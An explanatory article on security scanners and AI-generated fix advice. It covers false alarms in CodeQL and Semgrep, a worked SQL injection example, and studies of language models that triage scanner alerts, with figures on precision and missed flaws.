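# The reliability of automated fix advice from AI security scanners

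## How security scanners find flaws and suggest fixes

A security scanner is a program that searches software for flaws an attacker could exploit. It may examine the source code, the outside libraries the code relies on, or the application while it runs. The scanner raises an alert for each suspected flaw, and a developer must decide whether the flaw is real, whether it matters and how to repair it. Scanners have long offered some help with the repair, usually a paragraph of general guidance. Now that large language models can write usable code, many scanners also write the repair for a developer to review. "Fix advice" means any of this help, from general guidance to finished code.

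The reliability of fix advice depends on both the suggested code and the accuracy of the alert that prompted it. If the alert is mistaken, even a well-written fix changes something that worked.

### Kinds of scanner

Static analysis, or static application security testing (SAST), examines source code without running it. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the simplest static scanners only search for any use of an outdated function, while the most elaborate can verify that code implements a communication protocol faithfully. A static scanner can examine code that rarely runs, but because it works from what the program might do, it can also raise alerts about events that never happen in practice. CodeQL, a static scanner owned by the code-hosting service GitHub, is the main example below.

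Dynamic testing (DAST) runs the program, feeds it inputs and watches the result. A fuzzer does this with huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for failures such as crashes, and a web application scanner tests websites in a similar way. NIST points out that dynamic testing has few false alarms, if any, since the program really did misbehave. But it can miss flaws because nobody can run every possible input, and a password written into the source code will probably never show up this way. A dynamic alert also identifies an input rather than a line of code, so someone still has to find the line to change.

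Dependency scanning, or software composition analysis, checks an application's third-party code. The scanner lists the application's libraries and their versions, then compares the list with databases of known vulnerabilities. Researchers can report a new vulnerability in old code at any time, so an unchanged application may get a new alert. A matching version number does not prove that the application uses the faulty part of the library.

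The newest scanners use language models to read the code. Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, contrasts its Claude Code Security with rule-based static analysis, which matches code against known patterns and often misses flaws in business logic or access control. Claude traces how data moves through the application, then re-examines each finding and tries to disprove it. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the later public beta, adds a threat model (a description of where attackers could get in and what they would want) that the customer can edit.

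OpenAI's scanner has a similar design. OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a tool that builds a threat model of the project, looks for vulnerabilities, tries to reproduce each one in an isolated environment and only then proposes a patch. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an earlier agent that also compared each new change with the whole codebase and read through the project's history. These are vendors' accounts of their own products, and a verification step can itself be mistaken.

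### What an alert contains

An alert identifies the tool that raised it, the line of code and the nature of the problem. In GitHub's *Code scanning alerts*, an alert also has a severity level and the date the problem first entered the code. Alerts for some flaws include a data-flow path, which shows how data travels from a source, such as a web form, to a sink, the operation where it can do damage. GitHub groups paths that lead to the same unsafe operation under one alert, so a fix that blocks only one path may leave the others open.

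Most alerts also carry a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. Broader types contain narrower ones. MITRE's *CWE-89* places SQL injection under a type for data queries in general, and above one for Hibernate, a Java database library.

A CVE identifier looks like a CWE identifier but refers to one specific vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains that the programme keeps a single record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability in its catalogue. Dependency alerts usually cite a CVE because they concern a published flaw in a particular library. A static alert about a company's own code normally has only a CWE, because nobody has published the flaw, which may be new.

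Severity scores deserve some caution because CodeQL assigns them to rules rather than individual flaws. When GitHub adds a security rule to CodeQL, its engineers collect the scores of all CVEs with the same weakness type on CVSS, the industry's standard scale from 0 to 10, and give the rule the 75th percentile. Every alert from CodeQL's Python rule for SQL injection therefore has a score of 8.8, which counts as High, regardless of how sensitive the data in the database is.

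### True and false alerts

An alert about a real flaw is a true positive, and an alert about a flaw that is not there is a false positive. A real flaw that the scanner misses is a false negative. Harmless code that it rightly leaves alone is a true negative. Two ratios summarise how a scanner performs:

- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives), the share of alerts that point to real flaws.
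- Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), the share of real flaws that the scanner reports.

Suppose an application has 20 real flaws, and a scanner raises 60 alerts, of which 15 are correct. Its precision is 15/60, or 25%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. If a filter then discards 40 of the 45 false alarms and 3 of the true alerts, precision rises to 12/17, about 71%, and recall drops to 12/20, or 60%. Whether the filter is an improvement depends on how the harm from a missed flaw compares with the value of an hour of a developer's time.

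Recall is much harder to measure than precision. Measuring precision requires checking only the alerts, while measuring recall requires knowing about every real flaw in the code, including those that no tool has found.

### One alert, from detection to merge

Take a website that shows user profiles. The web address ends in a username, and the application looks that name up in its database. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, the help page for the relevant CodeQL rule, contains this faulty line of Python:

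`cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '%s'" % username)`

SQL is the language in which applications send commands to databases, and this line pastes the visitor's text straight into such a command. With the name `alice` it works as intended. A visitor who enters `x' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation early, and the database receives a different command:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`

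Since `'a'='a'` is always true, the command matches every user in the table. MITRE explains this attack and a worse one, in which the visitor's text deletes the table's contents on databases that accept several commands at once.

Between this line and its repair, error can enter at five points: the alert, the triage, the advice, the check and the human decision.

CodeQL follows the username from its source, the web address, to its sink, the call that runs the command. It finds nothing that would make the text safe, so it raises an alert. The alert would be wrong if a function that CodeQL does not recognise as a safeguard had already rejected every name containing a quotation mark. If CodeQL misses a flaw, it raises no alert, and nothing later in the process can correct the mistake.

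Triage comes next, when someone decides whether the alert is real and how urgent it is. In GitHub's example, the site accepts any character in the username except a slash, so the quotation mark gets through and the flaw is real. The same line in a script that only administrators can run would raise the same alert, but an outside attacker might have no way to reach it. A high volume of reports makes these judgements harder, and CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) describes valuable reports arriving mixed in with poor ones. When an AI agent does the triage, OpenSSF (2026), the Open Source Security Foundation, recommends finding possible flaws in one step and confirming them in another, because an agent that attempts both at once often dismisses real vulnerabilities.

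A proof of concept (PoC), an input or script that triggers a flaw, can remove much of the doubt about whether the flaw exists. Here, a request with `x' OR 'a'='a` as the username would work. CSET's *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle* notes that defenders, as well as attackers, need to exploit vulnerabilities to prove they are real. OpenAI makes the same argument for the PoCs that its scanner can build, in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026). A failed attempt to trigger the flaw is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist, because a different input might have worked.

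Then comes the advice. For this flaw the standard repair is to send the command and the data to the database separately:

`cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = %s", [username])`

Programmers call this a parameterised query. The database now treats whatever the visitor typed as a name to look for, never as part of the command. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, lists this technique as its first defence. It strongly discourages the older habit of escaping, which means marking special characters in the input so that the database reads them as ordinary text. The edit that turns the old line into the new one is a patch, a concrete change to the code meant to repair a flaw.

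Researchers use the term "oracle" for the check that decides whether a patch counts as a success. A developer might rerun CodeQL, run the project's own tests or try the proof of concept (PoC) again. Each of these can pass a bad patch. If CodeQL no longer reports the flaw, that shows only that its rule no longer matches, and tests that include no unusual names will not reveal that the patch broke the handling of such names. A patch that passes the available checks is plausible, but not necessarily correct.

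Finally, a person decides whether to accept the patch, which usually arrives as a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the project. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes a page with separate tabs for the discussion, the successive edits and the results of automated tests. A reviewer merges the patch, asks for changes or rejects it. The reviewer may approve a bad patch because every test passed, or reject a good one for lack of time to understand it. After the merge, the alert on the project's main branch closes, but people who run their own copies of the software remain exposed until they install the new version.

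### Four forms of fix advice

The oldest form of fix advice is generic text. CodeQL's help page for the Python rule recommends query parameters or prepared statements and shows a short example. GitHub's *Query built from user-controlled sources* does the same for Java, with a question mark as the placeholder for the value. Each rule has one such text, so every alert from that rule comes with the same advice. Even when the advice is sound, the developer may still have to adapt it to their own code.

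Dependency scanners recommend a version upgrade. GitHub's Dependabot first checks whether the project can move to a patched version of the library without disrupting its other dependencies. According to GitHub's *Dependabot security updates*, it then opens a pull request for the lowest version that contains the patch, or reports an error if it cannot. Some of these pull requests include a compatibility score, which is the percentage of automated test runs that passed when other public projects made the same upgrade. A high score is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the upgrade will work in the user's own project, which those tests didn't cover.

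In the third form, a language model writes a code suggestion for a specific alert. GitHub's Copilot Autofix, for example, produces a single suggested change with an explanation, and the developer reviews and applies it. Unlike the generic help text, the suggestion uses the project's own variable names and libraries and looks finished.

An agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. A developer assigns an alert to GitHub's agent, which explores the relevant files, writes a fix and reruns CodeQL. If the alert persists, the agent tries again, and at the end it opens a draft pull request. This typically takes two to four minutes, according to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026). GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* says that the agent cannot confirm a fix for an alert from a custom rule or the extended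 security set, because it reruns CodeQL with the default set of rules.

GitHub's agent leaves the merge to a person. But OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that many developers run coding agents with automatic acceptance switched on, so the agent acts with the developer's full permissions and hardly anyone reviews its work.

### Wrong, mismatched and harmful advice

Wrong advice leaves the flaw in place or changes code that had no flaw. In the profile example, a tool might suggest code that correctly sends the username separately but keeps the two quotation marks around the placeholder, writing `'%s'` instead of `%s`. Those two characters are the only difference from the correct line, but GitHub's help page marks this version as vulnerable. Most database libraries add their own quotation marks, so the two opening marks form an empty piece of text. The visitor's input then falls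 outside that text, and the database reads it as a command.

Advice is mismatched when it would suit another flaw, framework or version, but not the one in question. Suppose a visitor chooses how to sort a list, and the application pastes that choice into the SQL command. The scanner reports SQL injection, for which the usual advice is a parameterised query. But a parameter can stand only for a value, not for a table name, a column name or a sort direction, so a developer who follows the advice ends up with code that does not work. For these cases, OWASP recommends checking the input against a short list of permitted choices or redesigning the query.

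Harmful advice adds a flaw, breaks intended behaviour or hides a flaw that remains. For example, a tool could suggest deleting every apostrophe from the username before the lookup. That would stop the attack shown above, but it would also make the profile of anyone called O'Reilly impossible to find. MITRE uses the same surname in its example of a site that stores names, where deleting the apostrophe would record the name incorrectly. A fix can also introduce a flaw from outside the project. In *What is an Application Card?*, which describes the limits of its AI security features, GitHub warns that a suggested fix may add a dependency that the model made up. The invented name may be so plausible that someone else has published a package under it.

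The categories can overlap. If the misplaced quotation marks also stopped the scanner's alert, the advice would be both wrong and harmful, because the flaw would remain but the scanner would no longer report it.

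## False alarms from static analysis

### Why static analysers raise false alarms

No algorithm can work out, for every possible program, whether a given line will ever misbehave. A static analyser therefore works from a simplified model of the program and usually reports any dangerous path it cannot rule out. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the things such models simplify, including pointer aliasing (two names for the same piece of memory), code in external libraries, and conditional compilation, where build settings decide which lines end up in the program.

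Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, looked for the causes of false alarms in real Java code. They ran CodeQL's extended security rules on 167 vulnerable versions of 110 projects, took the ten rules with the most false alarms and examined 50 examples from each by hand. CodeQL had usually matched the intended pattern but lacked some fact about the project that made the pattern harmless.

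In 36.6% of the 500 cases, the code already contained a check or constraint that CodeQL had missed. For example, Fuseki, a database server from the Apache Jena project, takes a dataset's name from a web request and deletes the matching directory. CodeQL raised an alert because the sender of the request seemed able to choose which files to delete. But Fuseki first looks the name up in its register of datasets and rejects any name that is not there. CodeQL's rule does not recognise that lookup as a safeguard.

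Another 29.4% of the false alarms concerned code that attackers could not reach in normal use, such as tests, examples and setup scripts. For example, Apache Tika, a tool for extracting text from documents, builds an SQL command by joining pieces of text, much like the faulty profile page described earlier. But it does so in an offline program that evaluates Tika and takes no input from untrusted users. Half of the SQL false alarms in the sample came from non-production code.

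In a further 27.6%, CodeQL had no information about who controlled the data or who could read the output. One method in Apache Kylin, a data analysis system, copies a file to a location that depends on a web request. CodeQL traced the data correctly, but only administrators can call the method. Sajadi and colleagues count this alert as false, though a company worried about rogue administrators might disagree.

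The remaining 6.4% involved locks that the code did release, or operations that were less dangerous than the rule implied. The sample had equal numbers of alerts from each rule, so these shares don't describe the mix a developer would see. The sample came from 19,456 alerts, and one rule, which checks for user input written to logs, produced 11,613 of them.

### The trade-off with missed flaws

Adding exceptions to an analyser's rules can reduce false alarms, but it can also hide real flaws. Sajadi and colleagues wrote exceptions for the patterns they had found, and these removed 409 of the 500 false alarms. That figure overstates how well the exceptions work, since the researchers wrote them after studying the same 500 cases. On the full output of the ten rules, the exceptions removed only 15.8% of the reported paths and locations. They also removed 7 of the 56 results that pointed to known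 vulnerabilities, in some cases because the flaw was in code that looked like a test or an example. CodeQL had few correct results to lose, since its ten rules had found only 7 of the 81 known vulnerabilities to which they applied.

Many of the exceptions depended on details of one project, so Sajadi and colleagues asked two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to adapt them to other projects. With the researchers' exceptions as templates, the agents succeeded on 56% and 62% of 50 tasks. Without the templates, each succeeded on 28%.

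Results for successive CodeQL releases show the trade-off in the other direction. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, collected 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half still vulnerable and half already fixed. They counted a snapshot as flagged if CodeQL reported any security problem in the files the fix changed.

| CodeQL release | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Fixed snapshots flagged | Precision |
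|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% | 48% |
| 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% | 50% |
| 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% | 49% |

The 2026 release of CodeQL flagged almost three times as large a share of both the vulnerable and the fixed snapshots as the 2021 release did. It flagged more snapshots without getting better at telling the two kinds apart. The rules and the method of reading the code also changed between the releases, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of an upgrade.

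However, a scanner can find more flaws without raising more alerts. The 2024 release of Infer, another static analyser, flagged 10.2% of vulnerable snapshots and 5.1% of fixed ones. The 2026 release flagged fewer of the vulnerable snapshots (8.5%) and more of the fixed ones (8.9%).

### Why most alerts can be false when flaws are rare

Even a fairly accurate analyser will raise mostly false alarms if few places in the code are flawed. Suppose it examines 10,000 code locations, 1% of which contain a flaw, and that it detects 80% of the flawed locations but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will then raise 80 correct alerts and 495 false alarms.

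- There are 100 flawed locations, and the analyser reports 80 of them.
- There are 9,900 harmless locations, and the analyser raises a false alert at 495 of them.
- Precision is 80 ÷ (80 + 495), or about 14%.

In general, if *p* is the share of locations with a flaw, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate:

precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Better recall hardly improves precision here. An analyser that found all 100 flaws would still have a precision of 17%. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would leave 99 false alerts and raise precision to 45%.

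Precision also depends on how much of the code is flawed. If 10% of the locations were flawed, the same analyser would raise 800 true alerts and 450 false ones, for a precision of 64%. A test set in which half the samples are vulnerable therefore makes an analyser look far more precise than it would be on a project with few flaws. Precision also falls as developers fix the flaws it reports. Once they have repaired the 80 reported flaws, a new scan of otherwise unchanged code gives 495 false alerts and no true ones.

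Some writers use "false-alarm rate" for the share of harmless code that triggers an alert, and others use it for the share of alerts that are false. In this example, the first is 5% and the second is 86%.

### CodeQL and Semgrep against human reviewers

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) compared human judgement of 1,080 Python samples with the output of CodeQL and Semgrep, a scanner that mainly searches for patterns in code. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the samples by answering each of 108 programming tasks ten times, and was prompted to criticise and revise its own code. Each task tests for one type of weakness from the CWE Top 25, a list of especially dangerous weaknesses.

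One trained reviewer read all 1,080 samples, and another independently read one sample from each task. Their labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A faculty expert settled any disagreements the reviewers couldn't resolve through discussion.

The reviewers judged 61% of the samples secure, while Semgrep passed 60% and CodeQL 80%. Although Semgrep's total nearly matched the reviewers', it agreed with them on only 65% of individual samples. CodeQL agreed with them on 61%, the same as a program that called every sample secure.

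Semgrep's total count of flaws looked accurate because its roughly 190 missed flaws and 210 false alarms nearly cancelled out. Its recall was 54% and its precision was 52%. CodeQL raised fewer false alarms but missed more flaws, with a precision of 67% and a recall of 34%. When both scanners flagged the same sample, precision rose to 76%, but they both flagged only 30% of the vulnerable samples.

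The published figures are not fully consistent. CodeQL's precision and recall imply that its results matched the reviewers' on about 68% of samples rather than the published 61%, and Semgrep's imply 63% rather than 65%. By either set of figures, each scanner was wrong about roughly a third of the samples or more.

The reviewers looked only for the weakness that each task was designed to test, so a "secure" sample could contain another flaw. Nobody checked the scanners' alerts about other weaknesses. Short Python samples from one model are also weak evidence about large applications.

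Still, the result matters for research on automated fixes, which often relies on a scanner to judge whether code is secure. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine papers from 2025 on secure code generation. Eight used static analysis tools to evaluate the code, and four of those included no manual inspection. Scanners can also miss flaws in a model's code. Static analysis raised no alert on one GPT-4o sample that was supposed to allow redirects only to a trusted website. The code might have accepted an address with the trusted name before an @ sign and a hostile one after it.

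### Why measured rates differ

Du and colleagues studied 433 alerts that BkCheck, an analyser built by the Chinese technology company Tencent, raised in advertising software. The alerts covered null pointers, out-of-bounds access and division by zero. Developers and then dedicated reviewers had examined each one, and 328, or 76%, were false. Inspecting an alert took 10 to 20 minutes on average, so the false ones alone would take about 55 to 110 hours. Du and colleagues also cite earlier studies of null-pointer alerts on the Linux kernel, in which more than 95% of the alerts from open-source analysers were false.

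These numbers come from different tools and different code. BkCheck can scan a program without compiling it, while Infer follows the project's build. The programming language also determines which mistakes are possible. Much of the work on C concerns memory and pointers, whereas the false alarms in the Java study mostly concerned data from users and who could be trusted with it.

The choice of rules can matter as much as the choice of tool. In the study by Tang and colleagues, one generic Semgrep rule produced 63% of the findings that counted towards Semgrep's score. In the Java study, two logging rules produced three-quarters of the false alarms from the ten selected rules. A team could remove most of those alarms by switching off the two rules, but it would also miss any real logging flaws they might find.

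Researchers also disagree about what makes an alert false. Before their manual review, Sajadi and colleagues counted an alert as true only if it passed through code connected with the project's known vulnerability. By that standard, an alert about a real but unpublished flaw is false. Tang and colleagues counted any alert on an already fixed snapshot as false, even though the same files might contain a different flaw. Their numbers are therefore better evidence of whether CodeQL detects a particular repair than of how many of its alerts a developer should dismiss.

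The scoring can credit a scanner for a warning unrelated to the vulnerability, as it did with HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers. In a vulnerable version from 2023, the 2024 release of CodeQL warned about a possible arithmetic overflow. The repair made HAProxy reject an empty Content-Length header, the field that gives a message's size, and didn't change the arithmetic CodeQL had flagged. CodeQL raised the same warning before and after the repair, and the scoring counted the first as a success and the second as a false alarm.

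Even careful human reviewers cannot always tell whether a warning is a false alarm. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes an attempt to check scanner warnings on 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from developers' conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers confirmed 56 vulnerabilities, but checking the warnings was the main bottleneck because many pieces were incomplete and lacked the surrounding project. The language models they tested also raised false alarms. For example, the models reported several possible weaknesses in a file that contained only one harmless line, which wrote to an error log.

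Many developers of research tools publish no error rates. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static security analysers, found that 182 papers used no statistical measure beyond a count to show that a tool could detect vulnerabilities. Only 43 papers reported precision, 39 reported recall and 9 reported the false-positive rate.

### How many false alarms developers will accept

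Much of the evidence about developers' patience is old and concerns bug-finding tools in general. In *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them professionals at one large company. All 20 thought the tools were worthwhile, but 14 complained about the output, including false positives and the number of warnings, and 19 said the results were hard to understand. Several wanted the tool to suggest a repair, and missing or poor quick fixes were the difficulty they mentioned most often. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) cites a later assessment of 46 tools in which more than three-quarters still had poor fix suggestions.

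For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) sent a survey on false alarms and other topics to 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers and received 375 replies. Ninety per cent would accept a tool if up to 5% of its results were false, but only 47% would accept 15%, and 24% would accept 20%. They therefore recommended that designers aim for no more than 15–20%. The analyser in the worked example above far exceeds that limit, with 86% of its alerts false.

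In the same survey, complaints about too many false positives ranked third out of 15, while complaints about too many missed issues ranked second from last. But when respondents had to choose, they split almost evenly, with 49.3% preferring fewer false positives even if the tool missed real issues and 50.7% preferring to find more real issues.

For *False negative*, Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 people about security analysers in particular and found a much stronger fear of missed flaws. Nearly all would put up with many false positives to avoid a false negative. An engineer who worked on car sensors pointed out that one missed bug could cost millions. A healthcare developer would accept five false positives to prevent one false negative, and some participants could tolerate a tool with at least 80% false alerts.

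The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Microsoft's developers answered questions about all kinds of code issues, including style, while Ami and colleagues asked about security and recruited some participants through their professional contacts. The 20 participants did not all agree, either. One had told an employer that a tool with 80% false alarms was a waste of time. Another had given up on security analysers because they found no real problems, but would have gone through 100 false alarms if there were real flaws among them. These developers seem to care more about occasionally finding a serious flaw than about a fixed limit on false alarms.

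Developers who say in an interview that they tolerate false alarms may also pay less attention to alerts when they are busy. Ami and colleagues discuss "effective false positives", a term for any report that a developer chooses not to act on. Some participants distrusted the idea because developers can be wrong to ignore a report. One warned that people who have dismissed many similar alerts may dismiss a real one out of habit.

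### What a false alarm does to fix advice

An automated fix for a false alarm is at best a harmless edit. Tika's developers could rewrite the SQL command in their offline program to use parameters, and this might help if somebody later connected the program to the web. But they would still have to review and test a change to code that had been working.

Other needless fixes can do damage. In the messaging system Apache RocketMQ, CodeQL warned that a method might not release a lock, a mechanism that stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The method did release it, in a `finally` block, which Java runs whether or not an error occurs. A fixing tool that trusted the warning could add a second release. Java's standard locks raise an error when a program releases a lock it no longer holds, so the added release could break a correct method.

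Rejecting unusual characters in Fuseki's dataset names, the obvious advice, would add little protection because the existing lookup already blocks unknown names. It could also prevent an administrator from deleting a dataset whose name contains one of those characters.

Developers had doubts about automatic changes long before language models wrote them. One developer interviewed by Johnson and colleagues had needed to redo automated edits by hand, and another wanted to know whether a quick fix would preserve the program's behaviour.

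A fix for a false alarm is hard to check because there is no real flaw, so no proof of concept can exist to test it. The remaining security check is often the scanner that raised the false alarm, and any edit that removes the alert will pass. A study that measures success by the number of alerts removed will count these needless edits as successful repairs.

An alert can also draw attention away from a real flaw nearby. A tool that followed CodeQL's warning in HAProxy would have changed the arithmetic and left the empty header alone, which might have removed the warning but not the vulnerability. This may not be rare. Tang and colleagues examined 39 findings from the projects where CodeQL's score had fallen most, and only 6 were on a line that the real repair changed. They had picked extreme cases, so the proportion does not apply to CodeQL's alerts in general.

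In the worked example, a tool that wrote a patch for every alert would produce 495 needless patches and at most 80 useful ones. If 2% of the needless patches broke something, a rate assumed only for illustration, they would introduce about ten new faults. Reviewers might catch some of these, and filtering the alerts first with a language model might prevent others. But reviewers would need about 80 to 165 hours just to establish that the 495 alerts were false, at Tencent's rate of 10 to 20 minutes per alert.

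## Language models that judge a scanner's alerts

Before anyone writes a fix, a language model can read an alert and judge whether the flaw is real. It may find a safeguard, or a fact about the project, that the static analyser's simplified model of the code left out. A fixing tool may write a needless patch if the language model keeps a false alarm, while a real flaw that it wrongly dismisses goes unpatched.

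### From alert to verdict

Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroFalse*, describe a tool of that name that reviews CodeQL's alerts in four steps:

1. CodeQL saves its alerts in SARIF, a standard file format for scanner results. Each entry contains the location, the message, the CWE type and the data-flow path from source to sink.
2. ZeroFalse collects the code along that path. Where the path crosses from one function to another, it includes the call and its arguments.
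3. It adds notes on steps that might make the data safe, and 10 to 20 short rules for the weakness type. The rules cover risky patterns, harmless ones and operations that people often mistake for safeguards.
4. The model receives all this in a fixed template and returns a verdict in a fixed format, with a confidence level.

*LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (Agrawal and Ahi, 2025) describes a similar tool for Semgrep's alerts that also prompts the model to explain its judgments. In one case, the model dismissed an SQL injection alert because the code converted the user's input to a whole number, which cannot contain a quotation mark.

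A harder example comes from the OWASP Benchmark, a set of small Java programs. About half of them are vulnerable, and the rest only look vulnerable. The program in this example puts the word "safe", the visitor's text and the word "moresafe" in a list, in that order. It deletes the first item, then takes the second of the two that remain and pastes it into an SQL command. CodeQL raises an alert because the visitor's text enters the list and an item from the list enters the command. A model that works through the list operations can determine that this item is always "moresafe".

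Some tools use an agent to judge alerts. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, compared agents with single prompts. On 50 CodeQL alerts from recent C and C++ projects, Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 21 of the 22 false alarms as an agent, but only 8 with a single prompt. It still recognised only 8 when the prompt contained every file the agent had opened. The agent's advantage apparently came from searching and reasoning in stages, not just from access to more code.

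### The Tencent study

Du and colleagues tested how well four language models could triage the 433 BkCheck alerts described earlier, of which 328 were false alarms and 105 were real bugs. They ran each query three times and took the majority verdict. With a basic prompt, the models removed only 26% to 52% of the false alarms and kept 62% to 84% of the real bugs.

Methods that combined a model with static analysis did much better. One of them, LLM4SA, puts the warning and hundreds of lines of surrounding code into a single prompt. Another, LLM4PFA, first works out which conditions must hold for the program to reach the flagged line with a dangerous value. An agent then looks up the relevant code and judges whether those conditions can all hold at once. If they cannot, the alert is false. LLM4PFA gave the best results:

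| Model used in LLM4PFA | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept | Time per alert | Cost per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 75% | 13 seconds | $0.020 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 88% | 17 seconds | $0.120 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | 79% | 16 seconds | $0.006 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 86% | 58 seconds | $0.003 |

LLM4PFA removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms but also discarded 12% to 25% of the 105 real bugs, or about 13 to 26. According to Du and colleagues, companies expect a tool to keep at least 90% of real bugs. Claude Opus 4 kept 94% with a simpler prompt that asked it to reason step by step, but it removed only a quarter of the false alarms. Du and colleagues conclude that models could replace at least one round of Tencent's manual review, but that people still need to do some of the checking.

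Language models save a lot of labour in reviewing alerts, not counting the cost of missed bugs. On average, each method cost at most 12 cents and took at most two minutes per alert, while human reviewers took 10 to 20 minutes. Reading a model's explanation also cut the time a person needed to check a warning from about ten minutes to three.

The models had the most trouble with long and heavily branched code. The functions that every method misjudged had, on average, 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than the average function in the dataset. The dataset may be easier than Tencent's daily work, because the researchers left out alerts with missing code. With those included, more than 90% of the alerts would have been false. The code was mostly C and C++, and the alerts did not cover web flaws such as SQL injection, so the results may not apply to them.

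### Counting the real flaws that a filter discards

A filter can have high accuracy and still be useless. Du and colleagues also tried LineVul, an older machine-learning detector, which dismissed every alert. It was right 76% of the time because 76% of the alerts were false, but it discarded every real flaw. A fair test therefore needs to measure both the share of false alarms removed and the share of real flaws kept.

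In the earlier example, an analyser raised 80 correct alerts and 495 false alarms. A filter with Claude Opus 4's rates from the table would leave about 70 real flaws and 30 false alarms, a precision of 70%. With GPT-4o's rates, it would leave 60 real flaws and 10 false alarms, raising precision to 86%. The GPT-4o filter would discard 20 real flaws instead of 10, but reviewers would have 20 fewer false alarms to inspect, saving them between three and seven hours at Tencent's pace.

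The vulnerabilities that a model wrongly dismisses can also be mostly of certain types. On the OWASP Benchmark, Xiong and Zhang got their best results from Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, a framework that lets a model explore a project and run commands. It reduced the share of harmless programs with an alert from 98% to 6%, but it also dismissed 314 of 1,411 vulnerable programs, or 22%. It dismissed only 1% of the programs with SQL injection flaws, where it could follow the data through the code. It dismissed 77% of those with weak encryption and 85% of those with weak hashing, which it sometimes treated as bad practice rather than real vulnerabilities. A team could let such a filter dismiss injection alerts and have a person review the cryptographic ones.

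On 50 alerts from real Java projects, GPT-5 in another framework, OpenHands, correctly dismissed 93% of the false alarms but also dismissed two-thirds of the real flaws. DeepSeek Chat in the same framework dismissed no real flaws but only 39% of the false alarms. Xiong and Zhang advise against letting a model suppress alerts automatically, whereas Agrawal and Ahi recommend it for every alert their model classifies as false.

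Filters also need a rule for technical failures, because a network error could otherwise hide a vulnerability. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a filter that keeps the whole batch of alerts if the model fails to answer or its reply is malformed.

### What small and curated datasets can show

Agrawal and Ahi tested SAST-Genius on 25 open-source projects with about 250,000 lines of code. Semgrep alone raised 350 alerts, of which 125 were correct and 225 were false. SAST-Genius, which passes Semgrep's results to a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on vulnerabilities, reported 170 real flaws and 20 false alarms. Precision rose from 36% to 89.5%.

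However, filtering cannot increase the number of correct alerts from 125 to 170, so SAST-Genius must have found at least 45 flaws in some other way. The fall from 225 false positives to 20 therefore does not measure filtering alone. The tool also scored 100% recall against a list of exactly 170 flaws, which would mean it discarded no real flaws. Agrawal and Ahi compiled that list from expert analysis and public reports, but they do not say whether the experts finished it before seeing the tool's results. They also do not say whether the training data, some of it proprietary, overlapped with the test projects.

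ZeroFalse's results on real projects come from only 58 alerts, 35 false and 23 real. With GPT-5, the tool dismissed 32 of the false alarms and none of the real flaws. With gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model, it dismissed 33 false alarms but also 5 real flaws. Even the GPT-5 result is weak evidence of safety, because a filter that discards 12% of real flaws would still keep all 23 about one time in twenty.

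The 58 alerts are not very varied, either. Two of the seven projects supplied 29 of the 35 false alarms, and one supplied 11 of the 23 real flaws. The vulnerabilities were all public by 2023, so the models may have seen them in training.

Iranmanesh and colleagues also ran ZeroFalse on 1,974 alerts from the OWASP Benchmark, where Gemini 2.5 Pro removed more than 85% of the false alarms, compared with 8 of 35 on the real projects. Their recall figures are not directly comparable with those of Du and colleagues, because they use "recall" for the share of false alarms removed, while Du and colleagues use it for the share of real bugs kept.

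In *SastBench*, Feiglin and Dar (2026) built a larger test from 299 published vulnerabilities and 2,438 Semgrep findings they presumed were false alarms. The best agent they tested, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept 58% of the real flaws, and 17% of the alerts it kept were real. If it had kept every alert, 11% would have been real. The agent scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect.

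*SastBench* may be a harsher test than ordinary triage. Some of the findings that Feiglin and Dar presumed false may be real flaws that nobody has reported, and the agents received the location of each suspected flaw without a data-flow path. Feiglin and Dar also did not test GPT-5, which did best in ZeroFalse. Still, the weak result on 2,737 cases is a reason to doubt near-perfect results on 58 cases.

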